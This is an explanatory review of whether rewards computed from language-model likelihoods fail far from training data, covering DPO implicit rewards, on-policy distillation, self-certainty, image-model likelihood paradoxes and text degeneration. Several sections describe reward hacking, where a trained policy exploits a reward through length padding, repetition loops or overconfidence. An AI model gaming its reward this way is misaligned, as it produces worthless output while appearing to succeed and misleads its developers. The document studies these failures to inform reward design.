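# Whether rewards derived from model likelihoods break down far from training data

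## What is a likelihood-derived reward?

A language model is a program that takes some text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. Developers first train it to predict large amounts of human writing, then tune it towards behaviour they want, such as helpful answers or correct solutions to maths problems. Much of this tuning is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, each response gets a score called the reward, and an update makes the high-scoring responses more probable. The reward can come from people, from a program that checks answers, or from an explicit reward model, which has a separate output layer that developers train to score responses.

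Developers compute a likelihood-derived reward from a language model's token probabilities, sometimes those of the model being trained. This takes little extra work, since the probabilities already exist and nobody has to train a separate judge. The concern comes from research showing that some other generative models give high likelihoods to images quite unlike their training data. If language models do the same with text, a likelihood-derived reward could be high for worthless text, and training would push the model towards writing it.

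### Probability, token by token

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Call the prompt $x$, the response $y$ and the model $\pi$. The model gives each token $y_t$ a probability that depends on the prompt and on the tokens before it, $y_{<t}$. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole response. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of that probability, and since logarithms turn products into sums, it is the sum of the token log-probabilities:

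$$\log \pi(y|x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If a three-token response has token probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, its probability is 0.1 and its log-likelihood is −0.69 − 0.22 − 1.39 = −2.30 nats. Because no probability exceeds one, an extra token can't raise the sum, and long responses tend to have low log-likelihoods however good they are. Many methods therefore divide the sum by the number of tokens.

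Two more quantities recur. The entropy of a distribution $P$ is $H(P) = -\sum_i P_i \log P_i$, the average of minus the log-probability. It is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P_i\,(\log P_i - \log Q_i)$$

It is zero when they match and positive otherwise. The order matters because $P$ supplies the weights, so a region where $P$ puts almost no probability contributes almost nothing, even if $Q$ is very different there.

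### Raw log-likelihood

The simplest option takes a fixed model $p$ and rewards a response for being probable under it:

$$r(x,y) = \log p(y|x) \quad\text{or, per token,}\quad \frac{1}{|y|}\log p(y|x)$$

In *Capturing Nuanced Preferences*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) use inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to recover a reward from behaviour, to argue that a model's probabilities can serve as a reward. They treat the model's raw output for each token as an estimate of the long-run value of choosing that token. The resulting token rewards add up to $\log p(y|x)$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. They then divide this sum by the response's length and train a small model to match a larger one's preferences among sampled responses.

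They also concede that the raw score can differ between phrases that mean the same thing. For example, "pros and cons" may be more common in the training data than "cons and pros" and so get a higher probability. Although they advocate the raw score, they correct for this by blending in the probability with which the larger model picks each response in a multiple-choice question.

Dividing the log-likelihood by length means that padding an answer with predictable tokens can raise its reward. Suppose a ten-token answer scores −2 nats per token. Appending ninety tokens to which the model assigns near-certain probability, at −0.01 nats each, lowers the sum from −20 to −20.9 but raises the average from −2 to about −0.21.

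### The implicit reward

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy, meaning the language model in training seen as a rule for choosing the next token, on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. It needs no separate reward model. Its reward compares the tuned model with a fixed reference model, usually the same model before tuning:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,[\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)]$$

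With β = 0.1, a response whose log-likelihood is −40 under the tuned model and −45 under the reference model gets a reward of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The tuned model gives it $e^5$, or about 148, times the probability that the reference model does. A response with log-likelihoods of −400 and −405 also gets 0.5, because the reward depends only on the difference between the two.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced this reward in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023); Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, lay out the steps compactly. The starting point is the usual objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which asks for the policy with the highest average reward after a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

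$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Now define a distribution that reweights the reference model by the exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is just the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is best when the divergence is zero, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

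$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute the last term, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, but DPO doesn't need it. DPO assumes the Bradley–Terry model of preference, in which the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, with $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. Since $\beta \log Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, it is the same in both rewards and the subtraction removes it. Suppose a rejected response to the same prompt has log-likelihoods of −62 and −60, and so a reward of −0.2. The earlier response, with a reward of 0.5, scores 0.7 higher, so the predicted probability that a person prefers it is $\sigma(0.7)$, about 0.67. Training increases these probabilities across the dataset.

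The cancellation works only within a prompt, so implicit rewards for answers to different questions do not share a scale. The derivation also applies only at the exact optimum, but the formula gives numbers for any two language models with the same vocabulary, whether or not training came near that optimum. The preference pairs directly constrain those numbers only for the responses they contain. For other responses, the numbers depend on how the model generalises.

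### Teacher minus student

On-policy distillation trains a small student model $\pi_\theta$ on its own outputs, with the log-probabilities of a teacher model $\pi_T$ as the signal for each token. If the teacher gives the student's token a probability of $p_T$ after the same preceding text, and the student gives it $p_\theta$, the token's reward is

$$r_t = \log p_T - \log p_\theta$$

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the teacher as providing a dense reward, meaning a score for every token, whereas a checker of final answers gives one score per response. In Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, the student samples a rollout (one complete response), and the teacher computes its own log-probability for each sampled token in a single pass. Each token's reward is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. The average of this reward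 over the student's text is minus the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T)$.

Summed over a whole response, the reward has the same form as an implicit reward with β = 1, with the teacher replacing the tuned model and the student replacing the reference model. But the student changes with every update, and the reward shrinks to zero as the student approaches the teacher.

Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means the teacher assigns high probability to the student's behaviour. That is true by definition, but it doesn't guarantee that the teacher's probabilities are sensible on text the student wrote. In the company's own example, a student treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher penalises the tokens where the reasoning goes wrong but not the wrong final answer, because that answer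 follows predictably from the preceding text.

### The policy's own confidence

Some methods dispense with any outside model and reward the policy for being sure of itself. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, trained models on maths problems with self-certainty as the only reward and no answer key. Self-certainty measures how far the next-token distribution is from $U$, the uniform distribution over the vocabulary:

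$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \mathrm{KL}\big(U\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Because $U$ supplies the weights, every token in the vocabulary counts equally, including those the model would never choose. For example, if a vocabulary has four tokens with probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, self-certainty is 2.08 nats. Sharpening the distribution to 0.997 and three times 0.001 hardly changes what the model writes, but it raises self-certainty to 3.80 nats. Self-certainty has no upper bound, whereas negative entropy, another measure of confidence, rises from −0.17 to −0.02 nats over the same change and cannot exceed zero.

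*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) lists further variants, including the probability of the whole response and the policy's average log-probability for its own response. The second has the same formula as the per-token raw log-likelihood, but the scorer is now the policy, so each update also changes the scoring rule.

### The likelihood of a known answer

Where the training data contain a correct answer $a^*$, the policy can write out its reasoning $z$, and the reward is the log-likelihood of that answer given the reasoning:

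$$r(x,z) = \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z)$$

*GeneralThinker* (2026) computes a likelihood-derived reward by cutting off the policy's response just before its final answer and adding the true answer in its place. Reasoning that makes the true answer more probable gets a higher reward.

Variants of this reward differ in how they combine the token probabilities. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) replaces the usual checker, which gives a reward of one for a correct answer and zero otherwise, with the policy's probability of producing exactly the reference answer. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) write this reward as $\pi_\theta(a^* \mid x,z)$ in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. It equals the expected reward from an exact-match checker. For long answers, the probability is so small that learning stalls, so Kwiatkowski and colleagues favour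 its logarithm.

In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) base the reward on the mean of the token probabilities. They compare an answer with token probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 to one with 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. The products differ fivefold (0.0063 and 0.0315), but the means are nearly equal (0.54 and 0.55). They also subtract the score the answer gets without any reasoning, so that the policy isn't rewarded just because an answer is easy.

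Unlike raw log-likelihood, this reward prevents the policy from changing the words being scored. The policy can change only the context before them, so any anomaly must come from the reasoning.

### Four ways to be far from the training data

Text is off-distribution for a scoring model if the process that generated the model's training data rarely or never produces it. Researchers have applied the idea to quite different things.

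The mildest case is new wording. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) create it by paraphrasing responses or translating them into French and Spanish, which changes the tokens but not the meaning. They distinguish this from a new subject, as when a reward model trained on general chat has to judge maths or code. The category depends on the training data. When they train on maths instead, other maths problems count as new wording and the chat data become the new subject. For text classifiers, *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) instead separates background features, such as genre, from the semantic features that decide the label. Moving from film reviews to book reviews is a background change, while a request for meal vouchers sent to a flight-booking system is a semantic change. Both would usually count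 as a new subject here.

Degenerate text has no meaningful content, such as an empty answer, padding, or a repetition loop, in which the same token sequence recurs many times. Tests that use paraphrases or a change of subject contain almost no degenerate text, because people or a competent model wrote the responses. A scorer could do well on both kinds of test and still give a repetition loop a high score.

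The remaining case concerns the prefix, the earlier text on which a language model bases its score for each token. In distillation, the student writes that text. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) argues that a teacher's strength on its own text does not guarantee reliable guidance on a student's. *O$^2$PD* (2026) tested this by having a teacher finish maths solutions that a student had begun. Alone, the teacher solved 85.8% of the problems and the student 73.8%, but the teacher's accuracy fell as the student's part grew longer. Some of that fall may only reflect mistakes in the student's part, and accuracy in finishing solutions only indirectly tests the teacher's token probabilities. The result is still evidence against assuming that a good teacher is reliable after any prefix.

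These cases can overlap. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) distinguishes prefixes with faulty reasoning from prefixes stuck in a loop. After faulty reasoning, the teacher splits its probability between continuing consistently and going back to correct the error. After a loop, the teacher's predictions match the student's and the signal disappears. In *Mismatch Matters* (2026), teachers that took over from a looping student continued the loop in 93% of cases.

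### Three senses of "break down"

Anomalous scores are the most basic failure. They occur when a model gives unfamiliar text a log-likelihood at least as high as that of ordinary text. Testing for them requires a trained model and samples of both kinds of text, but no preference data or further training.

A ranking is wrong when the better of two responses to the same prompt does not get the higher reward. Razin and colleagues measure accuracy as the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher reward, with half credit for ties, so guessing scores 0.5. Anomalous scores need not cause wrong rankings. If unfamiliar wording adds 30 nats to the score of every response to a prompt, the scores are all anomalous but their order stays the same. Ordinary log-likelihoods can also favour the worse response.

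A reward can be exploited only when a policy is trained on it. The policy shifts towards text that earns a high reward without having the quality the reward was meant to measure. This is called reward hacking, and Xiao and colleagues note that it occurs with implicit rewards as well as explicit ones. Ranking accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to whether this will happen, because a reward that ranks 95% of pairs correctly may still fail if training leads the policy to produce text like that in the other 5%. Even large errors do no harm on text that the policy never samples. He and colleagues found that confidence rewards first improved performance and later ruined it, so a short training run can make an exploitable reward look sound.

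## Why do generative models score some unfamiliar inputs so highly?

Researchers had hoped to train generative models on ordinary data and treat any input with a low log-likelihood as unlike that data. This looks safe because probabilities must sum to one, so a model that raises them on its training data must lower them elsewhere.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that the idea fails on common image datasets. They trained a Glow model on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and then scored photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. They reported scores in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower score means a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 photographs that the model had not seen averaged 3.464, and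 the house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the log-likelihood of the house numbers was higher by about 2,300 nats per image on average. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) also gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits (MNIST), which scored 1.833, than to clothing, which scored 2.958.

Nearly the whole range of house-number scores lay on the high side, so a few unusual images cannot explain the gap. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models left it almost unchanged. The gap was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have avoided it. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 photographs. The CIFAR-10 model scored images of a single colour even higher than house numbers, at 0.589 bits per dimension. Yet it never generated anything that looked like a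 house number.

Glow is a normalising flow, which reversibly maps each image to a point in a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same shift in a variational autoencoder, which compresses images into short codes and reconstructs them, and in PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel value from the ones before it. PixelCNN is the closest of the three to a language model, because both compute a log-likelihood one prediction at a time.

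### Simple images score highest

In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) scored a dozen datasets with one Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. Constant-colour images had the highest log-likelihoods, followed by greyscale characters, digits and clothes on empty backgrounds. Random noise had the lowest, clearly below CIFAR-10's. Colourful pictures of traffic signs had the next lowest scores, but these largely overlapped with CIFAR-10's.

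To vary simplicity on its own, they averaged the pixels of random-noise images within square blocks, from 2 pixels wide up to 32, where the whole image is one colour. The log-likelihood rose as the blocks grew. None of these images resembles a CIFAR-10 photograph, so familiarity can't explain the rise.

They measured an image's complexity by its size after lossless compression, for example as a PNG file. Across all the datasets, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10 and below −0.75 for models trained on FashionMNIST. The compressors were not fitted to either dataset, so most of the variation in these scores has little to do with the models' training data. However, the datasets range from blank images to pure noise, which makes a strong correlation easier to get.

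Serrà and colleagues then corrected for complexity with the score

$$S(x) = b(x) - L(x)$$

where $b(x)$ is the model's bits per dimension for the image and $L(x)$ is its compressed size in the same unit. A high $S$ marks an image as unfamiliar, because a general-purpose compressor describes it better than the model does. This is a likelihood ratio in disguise, since a compressor's file sizes define a probability model of their own.

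With plain log-likelihoods from Glow, a random house number scored below a random CIFAR-10 photograph only 8.3% of the time, far worse than guessing. With $S$, it did so 95.0% of the time. $S$ helped little or not at all with photographs about as complex as those in CIFAR-10. With PixelCNN++ (a later PixelCNN), accuracy rose from 52.6% to 53.5% for CIFAR-100, a related dataset with other kinds of object, and fell from 64.2% to 58.9% for TinyImageNet, another photograph collection. Complexity therefore accounts for the extreme cases, but correcting for it does not make the model recognize what the pictures show.

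### High density, almost no probability

Glow can score images of house numbers above photographs yet never generate a house number, because its scores are densities, meaning probability per unit of volume. The chance of generating an image in a region is roughly the density there times the region's volume. In many dimensions, volumes differ so much that they can outweigh the differences in density.

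A standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions shows this without any neural network. Each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1, and the log-density at a point $x$ is

$$\log p(x) = -\frac{1000}{2}\log 2\pi - \frac{1}{2}\|x\|^2 \approx -919 - \frac{1}{2}\|x\|^2$$

The squared length $\|x\|^2$ of a sample averages 1,000, so the average log-density is −919 − 500 = −1,419 nats. At the origin the $\|x\|^2/2$ term is zero, so the log-density is −919, which is 500 nats above the average sample. The log-densities of samples have a standard deviation of only about 22 nats, so in practice samples never fall near the origin. Nearly all of them lie in a thin shell, called the typical set, at a radius of about 31.6 (the square root of 1,000), because there is far more volume at that distance than near the centre.

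Data from a different distribution, with the same mean but a variance of 0.25 in every coordinate, have an average squared length of 250. Their average log-density under the original Gaussian is therefore −919 − 125 = −1,044 nats, which is 375 nats above that of the model's own samples. The chance that the model would generate a point so near the centre is below $10^{-138}$.

Nalisnick and colleagues had already found something similar in the images. House numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs have roughly the same average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less around them. Let $q$ be the distribution of house numbers and $p^*$ that of the photographs, with covariances $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_{p^*}$. A second-order approximation around the shared mean $x_0$ gives

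$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{Tr}\{\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\}$$

In the Gaussian example, the curvature is −1 in each of 1,000 directions and the variances differ by −0.75, so the formula gives exactly 375. For a restricted version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues showed that the formula gives house numbers the higher likelihood whatever the model's parameter values, which is consistent with the failure of the five-model average. When they shrank the variance directly by moving every pixel towards mid-grey, the likelihoods of both datasets went up.

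If samples come from the typical set, a score can be suspicious for being too high as well as too low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this into a test. For a batch of $M$ inputs they compute

$$\hat\epsilon = \left|-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p(x_m) - \hat H\right|$$

where $\hat H$ is the average of $-\log p(x)$ over the training data. They reject the batch if $\hat\epsilon$ exceeds a threshold, which they set by resampling ordinary data that they had held back from training. For single points from the Gaussian, the origin would score 500, the low-variance data about 375 and a normal sample around 20.

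The test caught several of the image pairs that plain likelihood had missed, though results for the same pair differed sharply between types of model. It also can't detect unfamiliar inputs that get ordinary scores. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, explain how such scores might happen. A flow has to map its data smoothly onto a Gaussian with a single peak, so if the data form separate clusters, the empty space between them may land in a high-density region. They trained a flow on two-dimensional data with two clusters and scored points from outside both. These points averaged −4.87 nats, not far below the training distribution's −3.25. When the flow used a two-peaked Gaussian instead, their average fell to −40.11. Clusters are not the whole cause, however, because their models trained on just one type of clothing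 still scored handwritten digits too highly.

### What flows learn from pixels

The argument from volume does not explain why the extra density falls on house numbers in particular. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson looked for an explanation inside the models in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020). The flows they studied consist of layers that each hide some pixels and predict them from the visible ones. An image's likelihood is high when these predictions are accurate. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so a layer that predicts each pixel from its neighbours will do well on almost any picture. The layers of a flow trained on clothing predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits just as easily, especially in the plain background.

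When a layer hides half of the image at once, it cannot fill in that half by copying neighbouring pixels. In a model trained only on images of clothes, the first layer failed to complete half a digit, as expected. Later layers succeeded because the first layer had encoded information about the top half of the digit in the bottom half, where the next layer could use it. Kirichenko and colleagues call this co-adaptation. It raises the likelihood of any structured image, whatever it shows.

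They also changed the models to see whether the scores would change. A flow explicitly trained to score one dataset high and another low could do so, so the models do not lack capacity. Narrowing the networks inside each layer, which leaves less room for general-purpose strategies, made digits easier to tell from clothing. Training on features that already encode the image's content also helped.

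These interventions make the account convincing for flows. PixelCNN has no layers that could pass information to each other in this way, so co-adaptation can't be the reason it fails. But PixelCNN does predict each pixel from nearby ones, so the point about local similarity probably applies to it too.

### Is the model simply wrong?

Applied to the true data distribution, the typical-set explanation implies that images of house numbers have high density under the distribution of CIFAR-10, a dataset of animal and vehicle photographs. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) find this implausible in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. Nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, even with unlimited samples, so the true density of house numbers should be zero, and any density the model assigns them is an error.

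They also doubt that the typical set deserves its special status. Among long sequences of independent bits, each with a 75% chance of being a one, the sequence of all ones is the most probable, yet it lies outside the typical set, whose members have close to 75% ones. Replacing one typical sequence with the all-ones sequence gives a set that is the same size and slightly more probable. Other sets can therefore be as small as the typical set and also contain nearly all the probability, so these properties are no reason to prefer the typical set.

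Even a small error can make a model score unfamiliar inputs highly. Suppose there are a million genuine items, each with true probability $10^{-6}$, and a model moves 1% of the total probability to 10,000 other items. Each genuine item drops to $0.99 \times 10^{-6}$, slightly below the $10^{-6}$ that each of the other items gets. The average log-likelihood of genuine items falls from −13.8155 to −13.8255 nats, a drop that would be easy to overlook. If the same 1% went to only 100 other items, each would be about a hundred times as probable as any genuine item, but the average log-likelihood of genuine items would fall by the same amount.

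Maximum-likelihood training does little to prevent this. It minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)$, which penalises a model heavily for missing real data but very little for placing spare probability elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues did better by training PixelCNN++ to assign lower likelihoods to chosen out-of-distribution images, while its likelihoods for ordinary images stayed high. But someone has to choose those images, and they also prove that any test based on a single input does no better than guessing against at least one alternative distribution.

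Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a model with no error could fail to detect anomalies. A density depends on the coordinates used to describe the data. Squeezing a region together raises the density there, and stretching it lowers the density, without changing the objects themselves. Le Lan and Dinh prove that for any strictly positive density, a suitable reversible change of coordinates can give the points almost any chosen scores. In one of their examples, about one pixel in a thousand is white and nearly all the rest are shades of black. The white pixels stand out to the eye, but the black ones occupy a region of colour space a thousand times larger. The two densities are therefore equal, and a perfect model would not flag the white pixels by their density.

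Zhang and colleagues reply that a point with zero density keeps zero density in any coordinates, so a change of coordinates can never make an input from outside the data distribution score higher than one from inside it. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the images makes every density positive. Zhang and colleagues concede that nobody can test whether the sets of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap.

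Part of this dispute does not apply to text, because token sequences have probabilities instead of densities, and stretching coordinates does not change probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh note that a weaker version of their argument still holds, because the probabilities also depend on the choice of tokens or of which phrasings count as the same answer. The example of the million items involves no coordinates, so it applies directly to text.

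The dispute still matters for rewards because the remedy depends on the cause. If estimation error is the whole problem, better training or examples of bad text should fix it. In the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, however, the model is exact and still gives its highest score to a point it never generates, so maximising log-likelihood would be a mistake there.

### Diffusion models and the shape of simple data

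Later work found similar failures in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in small steps, making it harder to blame any one architecture. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (2024), a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 gave images of house numbers higher scores than its own training images. The score was the lower bound on log-likelihood that diffusion models are trained to raise. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) found the same kind of failure using the likelihood of a single denoising step. However, *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes that certain energy-based models do score such outliers lower, though it also presents evidence that these models' densities can be inaccurate far from the data.

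Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, attribute the high likelihoods of simple images to the small volume they occupy. Images fill only a small part of pixel space, and simple ones can vary in fewer independent directions than complex ones. In a toy version, the ordinary data form a flat sheet in three-dimensional space and the unfamiliar data form a thin thread far away. Both have a standard deviation of 0.0001 across their thickness and 1 in the directions they extend, and the model puts one thousandth of its probability on the thread. Because the thread has so little volume, its peak density is about ten times the sheet's, even though only one in a thousand samples comes from it.

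This also explains why models give high density to data simpler than their training data, but not to more complex data. A model could give more complex data high density only by assigning them a large total probability, and it would then generate them. Kamkari and colleagues see their account as complementing that of Kirichenko and colleagues. In their view, geometry allows images to have high density even if the model almost never generates them, and architecture helps determine which images do. To support their account, they estimated the number of independent directions around each input and rejected inputs for which it was low. This method matched or beat other detectors built on the same models.

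Researchers have not yet settled on an explanation. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024) proposes that a single mechanism in normalizing flows causes both the bias towards simple images and the cases where unfamiliar inputs look typical. *Resultant* (2024) calls the fundamental cause unresolved and points out that complexity can't explain failures between equally complex datasets.

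### From detecting to optimising

A detector scores only the inputs it receives, which may never include the centre of the Gaussian because random sampling would need far too many tries to get there. An optimiser, however, moves straight towards the centre, because the gradient of the log-density is $-x$, which always points to the origin. With a step size of 0.1, 33 steps take a typical sample from a distance of 31.6 to less than 1. Reinforcement learning usually has no access to the gradient of its reward, but it pushes in the same direction by favouring high-scoring outputs.

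Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, faced this problem in robotics and video games. Their method, VIPER, trains a model to predict the next frame in videos of experts, then rewards an agent at each step with the log-likelihood of the frame its action produces. They recognised from the outset that the most probable video may not look like expert behaviour, and illustrated this with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. In 1,000 flips, a run of all heads has a log-probability of −511 nats, compared with −673 for a particular sequence with the expected 600 heads. An agent rewarded only for log-probability would learn to produce all heads.

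They therefore tried to match the whole distribution of expert videos. If $q$ is the distribution of the agent's videos and $p$ the model's, the quantity to minimise is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_q[-\log p(x)] - H(q)$$

so the agent should seek a high log-likelihood and a high entropy together. The Gaussian example shows what the entropy term does. A policy that shrinks its variance from 1 to 0.25 gains 375 nats of average log-likelihood, but its entropy falls by 693 nats, which leaves it 318 nats worse off. With both terms present, the best policy is the original Gaussian. Since the entropy of an agent's videos is hard to compute, VIPER uses an exploration bonus as a substitute.

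Escontrela and colleagues tested VIPER with the bonus on 28 tasks and report expert-level control without any hand-written reward. The video model gave random behaviour low scores, and one agent learned a task on a robot arm without demonstrations of that task on that arm. When they removed the bonus, the agents' behaviour collapsed. Log-likelihood alone was therefore not enough, but this doesn't prove that the agents had found the video equivalent of all heads, because exploration also helps an agent escape from a mediocre strategy. VIPER is still used as a baseline, and *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) runs it with an exploration bonus and a sparse reward for completing the task.

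Some of the failures came from frames unlike any in the training videos. In the experts' games of Pong, the opponent never scored. Agents began to play erratically as soon as the opponent won a point and the screen showed a score that wasn't in those videos. Hiding the scoreboard from the video model made play more stable.

On the robot-arm tasks, the video model gave high likelihoods to an arm that stayed still, and the trained policies hardly moved. Escontrela and colleagues suspected that this was partly because the arm starts slowly in the demonstrations and adjacent frames look almost the same. They fixed the problem by training the video model on every fourth frame.

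## Do language models make the same mistake on text?

Language models also assign higher log-likelihoods to simple inputs. They score random strings of words very low, as image models did with random noise, and assign the highest log-likelihoods to text with almost no content, such as an empty answer or one sentence repeated many times.

### What the most probable text looks like

The mode is the output that a model gives the highest probability. There are too many possible outputs to check them all, so developers use shortcuts to look for it. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial outputs and extends each one.

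*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) used exact search to find an English-to-German model's most probable translation of each of 2,169 sentences. Adding a token can only lower a translation's log-likelihood, so the search could drop any partial translation that already scored below the best complete one. The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences, and almost always for those longer than 40 tokens. Beam search with ten candidates never returned an empty translation, but only because it often missed the most probable one. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, was 30.3, while exact search scored 2.1. A stronger model still ranked the empty translation first for 25.8% of the sentences.

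When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, many were barely longer than that. When they made each translation the same length as the human one, exact search did slightly better than beam search. Searching for the most probable translation was therefore harmful mainly because it favoured short outputs.

In open-ended writing, the problem was repetition loops. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had OpenAI's GPT-2 Large continue the openings of 5,000 web pages for up to 200 tokens. Greedy decoding ended in a loop in 73.66% of cases and beam search in 28.94%, compared with 0.28% for the human text. Perplexity is the exponential of a text's average negative log-probability per token. It was 12.38 for the human text (2.52 nats per token) and 1.48 for the beam-search text (0.39 nats).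 The model assigned the loops a much higher likelihood than human writing, so they were not an accident of the search.

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 continuations with a wide range of log-likelihoods. Ratings rose with log-likelihood up to about −58 nats and then fell. For example, after a prompt about an American football team, a sensible continuation had a log-likelihood of −74 nats, while one that copied the prompt had −14. For another prompt, gibberish had −229. All the continuations were 30 tokens long, so a preference for short outputs can't explain the fall. In their experiments, continuations with log-likelihoods above the turning point made up less than 0.5% of the model's probability.

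### Do newer models still loop?

Those models all date from 2020 or earlier. Instruction tuning has since made loops rarer in ordinary chat, but they have returned in models that write out long reasoning. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open reasoning models problems from the AIME, an American school maths contest. They counted a response as looping if any 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76% of responses, and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family looped in 37%. Loops largely disappeared when the models sampled more randomly.

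For *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) wrote 700 tasks meant to provoke loops, such as long division to many digits and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The worst open model looped on 62% of them. Commercial models from 2025 looped much less often, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 7.4% and Claude Opus 4.1 at 6.7%. Neither looped on any problem from the 2025 AIME. Some models still looped over digits at a temperature of 1, where a model samples from its unmodified probabilities. On such tasks, a policy could run into loops during training without specifically searching for them.

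Loops also occur outside tests built to provoke them. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), models wrote with almost no prompt, and 6.8% of the outputs contained degenerate text. The share was 1.9% for DeepSeek models and 10.3% for Qwen models. *LZ Penalty* (2025) documents a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro looped in the coding tool Cursor, but notes that such cases are uncommon.

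Even without loops, a high log-likelihood is a weak sign of a good answer. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, compared log-likelihood with correctness for Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo3 models on six benchmarks. Across different questions in the same benchmark, answers with higher log-likelihoods were usually more likely to be correct, especially in maths. But they found no consistent relationship among several answers to the same question, which is the comparison reinforcement learning often makes.

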